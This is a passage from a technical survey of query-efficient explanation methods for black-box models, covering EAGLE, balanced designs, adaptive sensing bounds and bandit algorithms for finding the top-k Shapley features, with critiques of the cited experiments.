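Focused sampling ranks new candidates without regard to their proximity weight π, although a low weight means a noisier result. Chugh and colleagues include the weight in a method called EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations). With a noise variance of σ²/π in the information gain, the rule becomes

choose the x with the highest π(x) · xᵀΣx.

The weight π favours subsets that keep most of the input. Suppose the squared distance from the full article is the number of removed sentences, and the weight falls with distance at the rate set by Chugh and colleagues' kernel width. Removing ten of the 20 sentences then gives a weight of 0.41. After a run of the full context, the best next query keeps 14 sentences instead of ten.

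EAGLE starts with ten random queries. It then repeatedly generates 1,000 candidates, runs the ten with the highest scores and refits the surrogate. Those ten may be nearly identical subsets, because EAGLE scores all the candidates with the same covariance. Updating the covariance after each pick would avoid this without more model runs, since the update doesn't use the query results.

### Two bounds for EAGLE

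Chugh and colleagues prove a limit on how fast information can accumulate. If no query vector is longer than 1, and Σ is in units of σ², the sum of π · xᵀΣx over t queries is at most

2d · ln(1 + t/d).

Each query multiplies the determinant of the precision matrix by 1 + π · xᵀΣx. The sum of that matrix's diagonal entries starts at d and rises by at most 1 per query, so the determinant is at most (1 + t/d)^d after t queries. Later queries therefore add less information on average than early ones.

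The proof doesn't use EAGLE's selection rule, so the same limit applies to random queries. The limit bounds what any method can learn and isn't evidence that EAGLE learns quickly. Each term in the sum is at most 1, so the total can't exceed t. With 20 segments, the logarithmic limit is lower than t only after about 50 queries.

Their other result gives a sufficient number of queries. With probability at least 1 − δ, the length of the error vector (the square root of the summed squared errors) is at most ν once

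t ≥ (1/κ) · [(β + ‖w‖)²/ν² − 1], with β = σ√(d + 2√(d ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of true weights. The constant κ comes from an assumption about the queries: the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of π · x xᵀ must be at least κt. In other words, the queries must keep measuring every combination of weights, including the one they measure least, at a steady rate.

Chugh and colleagues conclude that the required number of queries grows linearly with d, but this conflicts with their limit of 1 on the length of a query vector. Under that limit, the d eigenvalues sum to at most t, so the smallest is at most t/d, κ is at most 1/d, and the bound grows with d². Growth is linear for ablation queries made of zeros and ones, whose vectors can be longer than 1. Random half-subsets, all with a π of 1, have a κ of about 1/4 once t is well above d. For the footbridge article,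 with σ = 0.35 and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives 229 queries for a typical error of 0.1 per sentence.

The theorem depends more on the eigenvalue assumption than on the selection rule. Random sampling satisfies the assumption, and Chugh and colleagues don't prove that EAGLE does, so the theorem is no reason to prefer EAGLE.

### EAGLE's experiments

The agreement scores for LIME and BayesLIME in the second section come from Chugh and colleagues' main test of EAGLE, which used 50 inputs from each of six datasets and 500 queries per explanation. Each stability score is an average Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both top fives divided by the number in either.

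The methods compared with EAGLE included three variants of LIME. GLIME samples perturbations mostly near the input, BayLIME adds prior information about the scores, and Tilia replaces the linear surrogate with a small decision tree. The last column of the table gives the number of queries EAGLE needed to match the D-efficiency that BayesLIME reached after 500 queries. D-efficiency is the factor by which the determinant of the covariance has shrunk, raised to the power 1/d.

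| Dataset | LIME stability | EAGLE stability | Best other method | EAGLE queries for equal D-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | 0.772 | 0.802 | 0.834 (Tilia) | 390 |
| Loan applications | 0.645 | 0.775 | 0.721 (Tilia) | 340 |
| Census incomes | 0.669 | 0.822 | 0.783 (Tilia) | 310 |
| Telescope signals | 0.647 | 0.785 | 0.648 (BayLIME) | 310 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.733 | 0.861 | 0.765 (BayesLIME) | 380 |
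| ImageNet photographs | 0.704 | 0.825 | 0.920 (GLIME) | 390 |

EAGLE was the most stable method on four datasets and second on the other two. Its lead over LIME on the criminal records is small compared with the standard deviation between inputs, which was about 0.11 for both methods. GLIME had the highest score on ImageNet but only 0.519 on the digits, so its advantage doesn't hold across image datasets.

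Agreement between runs is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a method can make the same mistake every time. The set-up may warrant some caution too, because in the original results DLIME, a variant designed to give the same explanation on every run, scored only 0.12 to 0.41.

The 22 to 38% saving in queries is measured by D-efficiency, which depends on the chosen perturbations and their proximity weights but not on the model's outputs. Nearby perturbations raise D-efficiency more because they have higher weights. EAGLE's rule maximises essentially this quantity, so the saving shows only that EAGLE does better than BayesLIME at a task BayesLIME wasn't designed for. On a measure of how consistent the scores' signs and ranks are across runs, EAGLE matched BayesLIME's 500-query average after 60 to 240 queries. None of these comparisons tests whether removing the top-ranked features changes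 the model's output.

Choosing queries takes time. With 500 queries on the criminal records, an explanation took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with LIME. When the model is this fast, a user could run far more random queries in the extra time. The overhead hardly matters for a hosted language model, since EAGLE needed 1.4 seconds in total for 100 queries, while Pan and colleagues' 100 model runs took about 34 seconds.

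### Balanced designs fixed in advance

When a rule ignores the results, the user can look for the best complete list of queries before starting, instead of choosing them one at a time. For a linear surrogate, the best list is known in many cases.

If the baseline is unknown and a of the T queries keep a sentence, the variance of the sentence's estimated weight is at least σ²/a + σ²/(T − a), as in the earlier comparison with low-regret algorithms. This bound is lowest, at 4σ²/T, when half the queries keep the sentence.

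A balanced design known as a Plackett–Burman design achieves this minimum for every sentence at once. With 24 queries, it keeps each of the 20 sentences in 12 queries and each pair of sentences together in six. Every other sentence is therefore present in six of the 12 queries that keep sentence 9 and in six of the 12 that remove it, so the effects of the other sentences cancel when the user subtracts one group's average result from the other's.

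Leave-one-out uses 21 queries and gives each score a variance of 2σ², because it subtracts one noisy result from another. The balanced design's variance is σ²/6, or a twelfth of that, for three more queries. (If σ² mainly represents misfit, the comparison is less direct, because leave-one-out measures each sentence's effect in the full context and the balanced design measures its average effect over many contexts.)

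Random half-subsets come close to the balanced design when queries are plentiful, but they do badly when T is only slightly larger than the number of segments. The effects of different sentences then overlap by chance, and separating them magnifies the noise. For least squares, the variance is roughly 4σ²/(T − n − 2), where n is the number of segments. With 20 segments, this gives:

| Queries | Balanced design | Random half-subsets | Ratio |
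|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.17σ² | 2.0σ² | 12 |
| 40 | 0.10σ² | 0.22σ² | 2.2 |
| 60 | 0.07σ² | 0.11σ² | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.04σ² | 0.05σ² | 1.3 |

A balanced list of 40 queries is therefore about as precise as 62 random queries, and it needs no adaptive algorithm. The advantage falls to about 5% by 500 queries. EAGLE's 24% saving on the digit images, which had 20 regions, thus probably comes mainly from the locality weight rather than from better-balanced queries.

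Misfit needs to be treated separately because a fixed design can turn it into a systematic error. In the footbridge article, sentences 4 and 13 are duplicates, so their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The 24-query design spreads this difference over the other sentences, typically shifting their scores by about 0.15.

Adding the complement of each subset removes the discrepancy from every score. A complement reverses each sentence's status, but two sentences that were both kept are now both removed, so the discrepancy has the same sign in both queries and cancels. The 48 queries then give scores of exactly 0.7 for sentences 4 and 13, 0.6 for sentence 9 and zero for the other 17. With 48 random subsets, the typical error would be about 0.14. With three copies of the year, some error would return, because complements cancel only interactions between an even number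 of sentences.

### How much adaptive measurement can gain

A fixed list wastes queries because it keeps testing sentences about tolls long after the results have shown that those sentences don't matter. Researchers in signal processing have studied the same problem, which they call adaptive sensing. Their task is to estimate a list of n numbers, most of them zero, from m noisy measurements, each of a weighted sum of the numbers.

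Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, compare adaptive measurements with measurements fixed in advance when each measurement's list of weights has Euclidean length at most 1. If k of the numbers are nonzero, random measurements fixed in advance give an average squared error of order (k/m) · ln(n) · σ². A scheme that located the nonzero numbers with half its measurements and used the other half to measure them would have an error of (2k/n) · (k/m) · σ². But they prove that no adaptive scheme can guarantee an error below a constant times (k/m) · σ², so in the worst case adaptivity reduces the error by at most a logarithmic factor.

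The worst case occurs when the nonzero numbers are about √(n/m) times the noise standard deviation. A scheme then uses up its measurements locating them. Larger numbers are easier to find. In a simulation with 128 measurements of 512 numbers, one of which was nonzero, two adaptive schemes did about as well as fixed measurements when the nonzero number was below this threshold. Above it, their errors fell rapidly to almost the level of a scheme given the location from the start.

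The useful sentences of the footbridge article are well above this threshold. If the user divides every query vector by √20 to keep its length at most 1, a weight of 0.7 becomes about nine noise standard deviations, while the threshold for 40 queries is 0.7 standard deviations. Adaptive queries would therefore look very promising if the user could choose any weighted sum, but an ablation query can only keep or remove a sentence, so it can't measure sentence 9 at five times the usual strength.

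Davenport, Massimino and colleagues (2015), in *Constrained adaptive sensing*, show how much such a restriction can limit accuracy. They consider measurements chosen from the rows of a Fourier transform. Every entry in these rows has the same size, so any choice of rows puts equal weight on every position. With s nonzero numbers, the worst-case total squared error is therefore at least (n/m) · s · σ², even if those numbers are very large.

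The same argument applies to ablation when +1 stands for a kept sentence and −1 for a removed one, since all entries again have the same size. It gives the same minimum of 4σ²/T per sentence. Even a user who knew from the start that only sentences 4, 9 and 13 mattered could not measure them more precisely than the balanced design, which also measures the other 17. Testing a toll sentence takes no extra queries, because the same query tests sentence 9. This result requires a linear surrogate, an unknown baseline, equal noise and at least as many queries as weights.

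Choosing measurements can help more under other restrictions. Davenport and colleagues also simulated signals that are sparse in a wavelet basis, where some Fourier measurements give much more information about the nonzero terms than others. Choosing measurements with knowledge of the nonzero positions could reduce the error in this case by a factor of roughly n/s.

The strongest positive result is in *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010). The method measures each of p numbers separately under a fixed total budget of precision. It first measures all of them crudely, discards those whose measurements are negative, and measures the rest again. Each step removes about half of the zeros but few of the positive numbers, so the remaining budget allows more precise measurements of the numbers that are left.

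With fixed measurements, a user can reliably locate the nonzero numbers only if their size grows with √(ln p). If a thousand out of a million are nonzero, they must be about 3.7 noise standard deviations in size. With distilled sensing, their size can grow arbitrarily slowly with p. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection and support estimation* (2012) reports that a modified version of distilled sensing is nearly optimal for detecting whether a sparse signal is present.

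Distilled sensing gains because ignoring one number leaves more effort for measuring another. Ablation has no such trade-off when the surrogate is linear and the noise is equal. The theorem also describes very long lists, and for p sentences √(ln p) is only 1.7 when p = 20 and 2.1 when p = 100.

### When the results should change the next query

Results become more useful when the conditions behind the balanced design don't hold. If a long document has more sentences than the budget allows queries, the user has to assume that most weights are zero. The search in the first section relied informally on this assumption to narrow 20 sentences down to two using six results.

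A sparse problem doesn't always require adaptive queries. If the user knows that exactly one of 20 sentences matters and there is no noise, halving the candidates each time finds it in at most five queries. A fixed list of five queries also works. The user writes each sentence's number as five binary digits, and each query keeps the sentences with a 1 in one of the five positions. A high result means the important sentence has a 1 in that position, so the five results give its number.

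If the noise variance is unknown but the same for every subset, the results help the user decide when to stop but not which subset to query next. If the variance differs between subsets, early results can show where the measurements are unreliable and need more queries. The toll sentences can also add to this noise if they interact slightly with the rest of the article. Keeping them all fixed would then make the other measurements more precise, an advantage the linear model doesn't include.

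Nonlinear effects give the clearest reason to use earlier results when choosing queries. In the earlier example, sentence 4 alone and sentences 4 and 13 together both returned 1.4 above the baseline, so the linear surrogate gave sentence 13 almost no effect. With a noise variance of 0.01, the surrogate's estimate of the information from querying sentence 13 alone is 0.8 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for an untested sentence about tolls. But querying sentence 13 alone would return 1.4, eight standard deviations above the prediction. A rule based on the surrogate's own variance can't find this error, because the variance is low where the surrogate is wrong. A surrogate with a term for each pair of sentences could allow for sentence 13 being either irrelevant or a duplicate of sentence 4, and would then give the query a high value.

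How useful a result is also depends on the goal. Someone who needs only the highest-ranked sentences can stop testing those that clearly rank too low, which is the idea behind top-k methods.

### Gaussian-process surrogates

A Gaussian process is a more flexible surrogate because it assumes only that similar inputs have similar outputs, not that the output is a sum of weights. A kernel function defines how similar two inputs are. With a fixed kernel, the posterior variance also depends only on the queried inputs, so a variance-based rule adapts to the results only if the user re-estimates the kernel from them.

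Saini and Prasad's UnRAvEL method (*Select Wisely and Explain*, 2021) chooses queries this way. Each new query maximises the posterior standard deviation minus the distance from a point near the original input. That point moves randomly, but the shift shrinks as queries accumulate, so late queries are very close to the original input. For a deterministic model, such queries add very little information.

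The evidence on UnRAvEL's stability conflicts. Saini and Prasad explained ten inputs from each of five datasets 50 times, with 100 queries per explanation. On the three classification tasks, their results correspond to a Jaccard similarity of 0.70 to 0.85 between the top five features, compared with 0.17 to 0.48 for LIME. A version with a linear kernel also did better than LIME on the two regression tasks. But on one of the classification tasks, which used census incomes, Chugh and colleagues, including Prasad, later measured only 0.28 for UnRAvEL with 500 queries, far below LIME's 0.67. The two papers used different models, but the reversal is so large that neither figure is a safe guide to a new problem.

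UnRAvEL is also slow, taking 73 seconds for 100 queries in Chugh and colleagues' timing test. Saini and Prasad found that its maps for ImageNet photographs after 100 queries looked like LIME's after 10,000, but they judged this by eye from a few examples.

*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman, 2020) makes more use of earlier results to choose queries. Each query covers a square of an image with grey and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A Gaussian process predicts this fall from the square's position and size. The next query is the square with the highest expected improvement, a measure that combines the predicted effect with its uncertainty. The method therefore concentrates on regions already found to be important, as a bandit method would.

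Mokuwe and colleagues tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs with 200 queries per image, and found that it outperformed covering squares on a regular grid and did about as well as methods that use the model's gradients. They scored each map by the share of its total importance that fell inside a box drawn around the labelled object. This rewards maps that highlight the object even when the model relied on the background, so a high score is only indirect evidence that the method finds what the model used.

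## Finding the k features with the highest Shapley values

The other bandit framing from the first section measures one sentence at a time, whereas a linear surrogate infers each sentence's effect from results for whole subsets. Each feature, here a sentence, is an arm. Each pull takes two queries and returns one marginal contribution, and the arm's mean is the feature's Shapley value.

In the footbridge article, sentence 9 returns 0.6 on every pull, and the 17 irrelevant sentences return 0. Sentences 4 and 13 both give the year, so each returns 1.4 on the half of its pulls where the other is absent and 0 on the rest. One pull per arm gives the exact scores of the other 18 sentences but very poor estimates for these two, which rank highest. Splitting the budget evenly would waste most of it, so a bandit method looks attractive.

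### Measuring errors in the top k

Kolpaczki and colleagues describe three ways to score a top-k answer. Binary precision is 1 if the returned set is correct and 0 otherwise. Ratio precision is the share of the returned features that belong in the top k. The inclusion–exclusion error measures the size of a mistake in the units of V. It is the smallest ε for which the Shapley value of every returned feature is at least φ* − ε and that of every omitted feature is at most φ* + ε, where φ* is the kth highest Shapley value.

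For k = 2, the correct answer for the footbridge article is sentences 4 and 13. A method that returns sentences 4 and 9 has a binary precision of 0 and a ratio precision of 1/2, and so does one that returns sentence 4 and a sentence about tolls. The inclusion–exclusion error is 0.1 for the first method and 0.7 for the second. A lender who must state the correct reasons for a rejection may care most about binary precision, but for most readers of an explanation, returning sentence 9 instead of 13 hardly matters.

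### Anchors and Neuron Shapley

Anchors, an early use of bandits in attribution, finds a small sufficient subset of features instead of a list of scores. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2018. It explains a prediction with a rule such as "if sentences 4 and 9 are present, the answer stays the same". A rule's precision is the share of random perturbations satisfying it that leave the prediction unchanged. Anchors builds rules one condition at a time, treating each candidate rule as an arm and testing the candidates on random perturbations until it can tell with enough confidence which are the most precise.

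In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied bandits to Shapley values themselves, and believed they were the first to do so. Their features are the filters of an image-recognition network, small units that each detect a pattern such as stripes. To remove a filter, they replace its output with its average output. V is the network's accuracy on a batch of images. The method removes the filters one by one in random order and records how far accuracy falls at each step.

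Neuron Shapley avoids about nine tenths of the runs by ending each pass once accuracy drops below a threshold and counting the remaining contributions as zero. It can stop this early because removing about 10% of Inception-v3's 17,216 filters at random is enough to ruin the network. Stopping early would help much less with the footbridge article, because V reaches its minimum only when sentences 4, 9 and 13 have all been removed, which takes about 16 removals out of 20 on average.

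The bandit part keeps a confidence interval for each filter and continues to sample only those whose interval contains the kth highest estimate. Filters clearly above or below that border need no more samples. After t samples with variance v, the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval is

√(2v · ln(2/δ) / t) + 7 · ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1)),

where δ is the probability that the interval misses the true value. The formula assumes that contributions span a range of 1.

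On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the rule found the top 100 with 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling took. The choice of interval probably accounts for part of this reduction. The second term of the formula doesn't depend on the variance, and with a δ of 0.05 and the tolerance of 0.0001 that Ghorbani and Zou set, that term alone requires about 86,000 samples per filter, compared with the around 100,000 that plain sampling took. The scores from the shorter run had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from the longer one, so the estimates were far better than such wide intervals suggest.

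The scores identified filters that matter. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 cut its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. The computation took 21 hours on 100 machines. Ghorbani and Zou put the total at about 45 million forward passes, but their figures of 3,000 passes through the filters and at most about 1,500 removals per pass would give at most about 4.5 million batches.

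Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, reuse both shortcuts to stop a network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. After each task, they estimate the filters' Shapley values, freeze the highest-scoring filters and leave the rest free to change. They continue sampling only the filters near the cutoff, but use normal confidence intervals, which are much narrower for small samples. When they split ImageNet into ten tasks, the final network classified 41.3% of images correctly, more than any other method they tested that stores no old examples. That comparison supports the choice of filters to freeze but doesn't measure how many evaluations the bandit rule saves.

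### The stopping rule and the greedy rule in SHAP@k

SHAP@k, the method for credit decisions from the first section, aims to find k features whose Shapley values are each at most ε below the kth highest, with probability at least 1 − δ. Kariyappa and colleagues use two ideas from the bandit literature in place of the obvious approach, which is to sample until every feature's confidence interval is narrower than ε.

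The first idea is a stopping rule based on overlap. Let h be the feature in the current top k whose interval extends lowest, and let ℓ be the feature outside it whose interval extends highest. Sampling stops once the upper end of ℓ's interval is no more than ε above the lower end of h's. The second idea is to sample greedily. Until the rule is satisfied, each step takes one more sample of h and one of ℓ, because the rule compares only their intervals.

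Suppose k = 2, ε = 0.05 and four features have these intervals:

| Feature | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.10 to 0.20 |

A and B are the current top two. B's interval has the lower minimum of the pair, and C's has the higher maximum of those outside the top two. The intervals for B and C overlap by 0.06, so the method samples both features again. If C's interval narrows to the range from 0.20 to 0.40, the method stops. A's interval is still 0.40 wide, but narrowing it to 0.05 would take 64 times as many samples of A and wouldn't change which features are in the top two.

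Kariyappa and colleagues tested the method on neural networks trained on four credit datasets, with k = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶. SamplingSHAP estimates each feature's value from separate marginal contributions, so SamplingSHAP@k can sample just two features at a time as well as use the stopping rule. KernelSHAP estimates all the values together from the same queries, so KernelSHAP@k uses only the stopping rule. The table gives the average number of model evaluations, with the saving in brackets.

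| Dataset | Features | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP@k | SamplingSHAP | SamplingSHAP@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 221,114 | 27,632 (8.0×) | 397,607 | 27,982 (14.2×) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 6,883 | 5,593 (1.2×) | 10,501 | 3,184 (3.3×) |
| HELOC | 23 | 59,230 | 12,986 (4.6×) | 95,641 | 9,221 (10.4×) |
| UCI Credit | 15 | 34,336 | 7,275 (4.7×) | 53,460 | 14,485 (3.7×) |

The savings range from 1.2 to 14.2 times, but much of this comes from the stopping rule rather than from choosing queries adaptively. On German Credit, KernelSHAP@k saves a factor of eight with the stopping rule alone and uses slightly fewer evaluations than the version that also allocates samples greedily. On UCI Credit, it uses half as many as the greedy version, which does better on the other two datasets. The comparison doesn't include SamplingSHAP with the stopping rule alone, so it can't show how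 much the greedy choice adds.

A stopping rule saves queries when the user would otherwise have kept querying until the estimates met a strict standard of precision. If a fixed budget of 40 queries runs out before the intervals separate, the rule can't improve the answer.

The strict guarantee also means the method requires many evaluations on small problems. Give Me Some Credit has 11 features, so it has 2,048 subsets. Kariyappa and colleagues replace missing features with fixed baseline values, which makes the evaluations deterministic. Evaluating every subset once would therefore give the exact Shapley values with fewer evaluations than any method in the table.

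### Gap-E, border uncertainty sampling, and successive accepts and rejects

Three other rules also concentrate samples near the border of the top k. Suppose k = 2 and five features have estimates of 0.90, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10.

Gap-E comes from Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, in *Multi-Bandit Best Arm Identification*, where the task is to find the best arm in each of several separate bandit problems. In the top-k version, the gap of a feature in the current top k is its distance to the best feature outside, and the gap of any other feature is its distance to the worst feature inside. The gaps in the example are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. Gap-E samples the feature with the highest value of

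−gap + c · √(B / (H · m)),

where B is the total number of samples allowed, m is the number the feature has had so far, and c is a constant. H is the sum of 1/gap² over all features, using the true gaps. A small gap favours a feature, and so does a small number of samples. The drawback is that the user doesn't know H in advance.

Border uncertainty sampling, from Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), needs no such constant. It places the border halfway between the lowest estimate inside the top k and the highest outside, at 0.475 in the example. It then multiplies each feature's distance to the border by its number of samples so far, and samples the feature with the smallest result. The second and third features are 0.025 from the border and the fourth is 0.075 away. If the estimates stay the same, the fourth feature gets another sample only after the second and third each have three times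 as many samples as it does.

Successive accepts and rejects (SAR), introduced in *Multiple Identifications in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Wang and Viswanathan, 2012), divides the budget into phases. In each phase, it samples all the remaining arms equally often, then decides on the arm with the largest estimated gap, accepting it if it is the current best and rejecting it if it is the current worst. In the example, SAR accepts the first feature and then looks for one more among the other four.

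Bubeck and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong answer from K arms and n samples is at most

2K² · exp(−(n − K) / (8 · L · H₂)), with L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

H₂ measures difficulty in much the same way as H. For the top three sentences of the footbridge article, K is 20 and L is about 3.1. Dividing the contributions by 1.4, so that they lie between 0 and 1, gives an H₂ of 98. The bound stays above 1 until about 16,000 samples, or 32,000 queries, so it is uninformative at realistic budgets.

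In simulations on six sets of arms with random rewards, SAR always beat uniform sampling, and Gap-E did slightly better than SAR when given the true H. Successive Rejects, which can only discard arms, was often worse than uniform sampling for k above 1, probably because it keeps sampling arms that already clearly belong in the top k. Bubeck and colleagues set each sampling budget to roughly the largest H for any k, which is about 4,900 samples for 15 arms with most means 0.025 apart.

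### Testing every feature on the same subset

All these rules decide which feature to sample next. Kolpaczki and colleagues also change the samples themselves, because a ranking depends on differences between scores. If each of M rounds gives features i and j one marginal contribution each, the estimated difference between their Shapley values has variance

(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2 · Covᵢⱼ) / M,

where σᵢ² is the variance of i's contributions and Covᵢⱼ is the covariance between the two features' contributions in the same round. The average squared error of the scores depends only on the variances. A positive covariance therefore makes the ranking more reliable without making any single score more accurate.

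Comparable marginal contributions sampling (CMCS) aims for positive covariance by testing all the features on the same random subset. A round works as follows.

1. Draw a size between 0 and n, with every size equally likely, then draw a random subset S of that size.
2. Run the model on S.
3. For each feature in S, run the model on S without that feature. For each feature outside S, run it on S with the feature added.
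4. Subtract the value without the feature from the value with it, and add the result to the feature's running average.

Each round is in effect a leave-one-out test around a random subset instead of the full input. Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the expected result for each feature is its Shapley value. Because every comparison reuses V(S), a round yields n contributions from n + 1 evaluations, whereas separate pairs would need 2n.

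With 20 features and a budget of 210 queries, CMCS completes ten rounds and gives each feature ten samples. Using a separate pair of queries for each sample yields 105 samples, or about five per feature. In the footbridge article, sentence 4 looks irrelevant if sentence 13 is in every subset used to test sentence 4. The chance of this is one in 32 with five samples and one in 1,024 with ten.

Adding features one at a time in random order uses almost the same number of evaluations per sample as CMCS, because each evaluation ends one comparison and starts the next. This makes it a useful control. In the experiments, the two methods had nearly the same average squared error, as the formula predicts, but CMCS was clearly better at finding the top k. That advantage must therefore come from comparing features on the same subset.

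The covariance depends on V. Kolpaczki and colleagues give an example in which V is 1 for the full set of features and 0 for every other subset. With 20 features, the contributions of any two then have a correlation of 0.95, and sharing subsets cuts the variance of their difference by a factor of 20. For sentences 4 and 13 of the footbridge article, the correlation is only 1/3. Sentence 9 always contributes 0.6, so its contribution has zero covariance with that of any other sentence.

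Kolpaczki and colleagues conjecture that the covariance between two features' contributions to the same subset is usually positive, but it can be negative. For example, one sentence might help only when sentence 13 is present, and another might help by the same amount only when sentence 13 is absent, with no other sentence affecting either. Exactly one of the two then contributes to any given subset, so testing both on the same subset doubles the variance of the difference between their contributions, compared with testing them on independently drawn subsets.

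### Greedy versions and their results

A full CMCS round includes every feature, even those whose place is already clear. Two variants start with full rounds and then include only some features. Like SHAP@k, CMCS@K tests only the two features at the border of the top k, h and ℓ, and gets their two contributions from three evaluations instead of four. Greedy CMCS considers each pair with one feature inside the top k and one outside, and estimates the probability that the outside feature has the higher Shapley value. It always includes the pair with the highest probability and adds others at random, favouring those with higher probabilities. It measures the contributions of all the chosen features to the same subset.

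The experiments covered ten tasks with 10 to 20 features each. In the seven "global" tasks, V is the accuracy of a model trained on a subset of the features. In the three "local" tasks, V is a model's output for one input. Kolpaczki and colleagues applied the SHAP@k stopping rule to all the methods, with k = 5, ε = 0.0005 and δ = 0.01, and counted the evaluations each method needed to satisfy it. The third column of the table shows how many subsets exist.

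| Task | Features | Possible subsets | SamplingSHAP@k | CMCS | CMCS@K | Greedy CMCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (global) | 14 | 16,384 | 38,998 | 137,861 | 30,995 | 39,071 |
| German Credit (global) | 20 | 1,048,576 | 21,939 | 56,738 | 16,437 | 22,327 |
| Bike sharing (global) | 15 | 32,768 | 4,850 | 13,053 | 3,982 | 8,894 |
| Bank marketing (global) | 16 | 65,536 | 15,124 | 39,144 | 12,000 | 16,260 |
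| Diabetes (global) | 10 | 1,024 | 3,723 | 7,793 | 2,976 | 4,593 |
| Titanic (global) | 11 | 2,048 | 4,852 | 11,036 | 3,884 | 5,782 |
| Wine (global) | 13 | 8,192 | 34,953 | 120,859 | 29,913 | 34,265 |
| Film reviews (local) | 14 | 16,384 | 626,346 | 3,351,274 | 568,261 | 447,252 |
| ImageNet photographs (local) | 14 | 16,384 | 135,851 | 578,670 | 108,267 | 261,586 |
| Adult income (local) | 14 | 16,384 | 18,464 | 55,779 | 14,406 | 16,160 |

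Plain CMCS and CMCS@K use the same stopping rule and the same kind of sample, so comparing them isolates the effect of adaptive allocation. Plain CMCS needed 2.6 to 5.9 times as many evaluations as CMCS@K. This comparison is much better evidence for bandit allocation than the SHAP@k results, where the stopping rule changed along with the allocation.

CMCS@K has a smaller lead over SamplingSHAP@k, needing 9 to 25% fewer evaluations. Using three evaluations where separate pairs need four would save 25% by itself, so this result doesn't show that covariance helps. The stopping rule is unlikely to reveal such a benefit, because it compares two separate intervals and ignores how the estimates vary together. Greedy CMCS needed more evaluations than SamplingSHAP@k on seven of the ten tasks, including nearly twice as many on the photographs. It had the lowest average on the film reviews, but the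 standard errors there are so large that its lead over CMCS@K could be due to chance.

On six of the ten tasks, even the best method used more evaluations than there are subsets, and for the film reviews it used 27 times as many. Evaluating every subset once would have been enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly, which is how Kolpaczki and colleagues got the correct answers for their tests. The sampling methods can use more evaluations than there are subsets because they evaluate the same subsets repeatedly and treat each result as new evidence.

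Their fixed-budget tests are closer to what someone with a limited number of queries would face. With independent samples as the baseline, the inclusion–exclusion error fell when all features shared a subset size, fell again when they shared the subset itself, and fell most when the method reused V(S). Greedy selection then roughly halved the error at the larger budgets. For k = 3, however, the greedy variants only roughly matched KernelSHAP, which doesn't adapt. On the global tasks, they did worse than Stratified SVARM, a non-adaptive method that averages the values of whole subsets grouped by size. Greedy CMCS often had an advantage when k was close to half the number of features. Kolpaczki and colleagues left Gap-E and SAR out of these comparisons because those methods performed worse.

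### Statistical guarantees for a ranking

Sampling until a difference looks significant raises the chance of a false positive. If there is no real difference, a test with a 5% error rate, repeated after each of ten equal batches, gives at least one significant result about 19% of the time. SHAP@k checks its intervals after every new pair of samples without correcting for the repeated checks, so its stated failure probability, δ, doesn't strictly hold. With a δ of one in a million, though, the actual probability could be many times higher and still be small.

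Goldwasser and Hooker's *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024, revised 2025) offers two ways to deal with the problem. Goldwasser and Hooker also object that SHAP@k allows wrong features into the top k if their values are within ε. Their methods aim to find exactly the right features, and optionally the right order, with probability at least 1 − α.

SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test, which allows the user to check after any number of samples and demands stronger evidence in return. It works with KernelSHAP. StableSHAP uses a more powerful ordinary test on separate marginal contributions. If the test can't separate features i and j, StableSHAP throws away the samples of both and draws new ones, so earlier results can't influence the next test. It estimates the number it will need for each feature as

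(z / (φᵢ − φⱼ))² · (σᵢ² + σⱼ²),

where φᵢ and φⱼ are the current estimates and z is 1.645 for α = 0.1. Sentences 4 and 9 of the footbridge article have Shapley values of 0.7 and 0.6, and their contributions have variances of 0.49 and 0. With these numbers, the formula asks for 133 samples of each sentence, or 532 queries in total. Separating sentence 4 from a sentence about tolls would take only three samples of each, though the normal approximation is poor for so few.

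Goldwasser and Hooker explained 30 inputs from each of five datasets 50 times. Ordinary Shapley rankings were fragile. On German Credit, they couldn't confirm even the top feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs. StableSHAP kept its error rate within the chosen limit in every setting. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors but failed to confirm the order of the top five in nine out of ten settings. For one census record, StableSHAP used only the initial 100 samples on the top feature, which led by a wide margin, and many more on features that were hard to separate.

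These guarantees assume that the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with known variances. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, consider that unrealistic for correlated data and propose RAMPART, which ranks features by their importance across a whole dataset. RAMPART trains thousands of small models, each on a random sample of the rows and about ten of the features, and averages each feature's rank over the models that include it. It then discards the lower-ranked half of the features and repeats with the rest.

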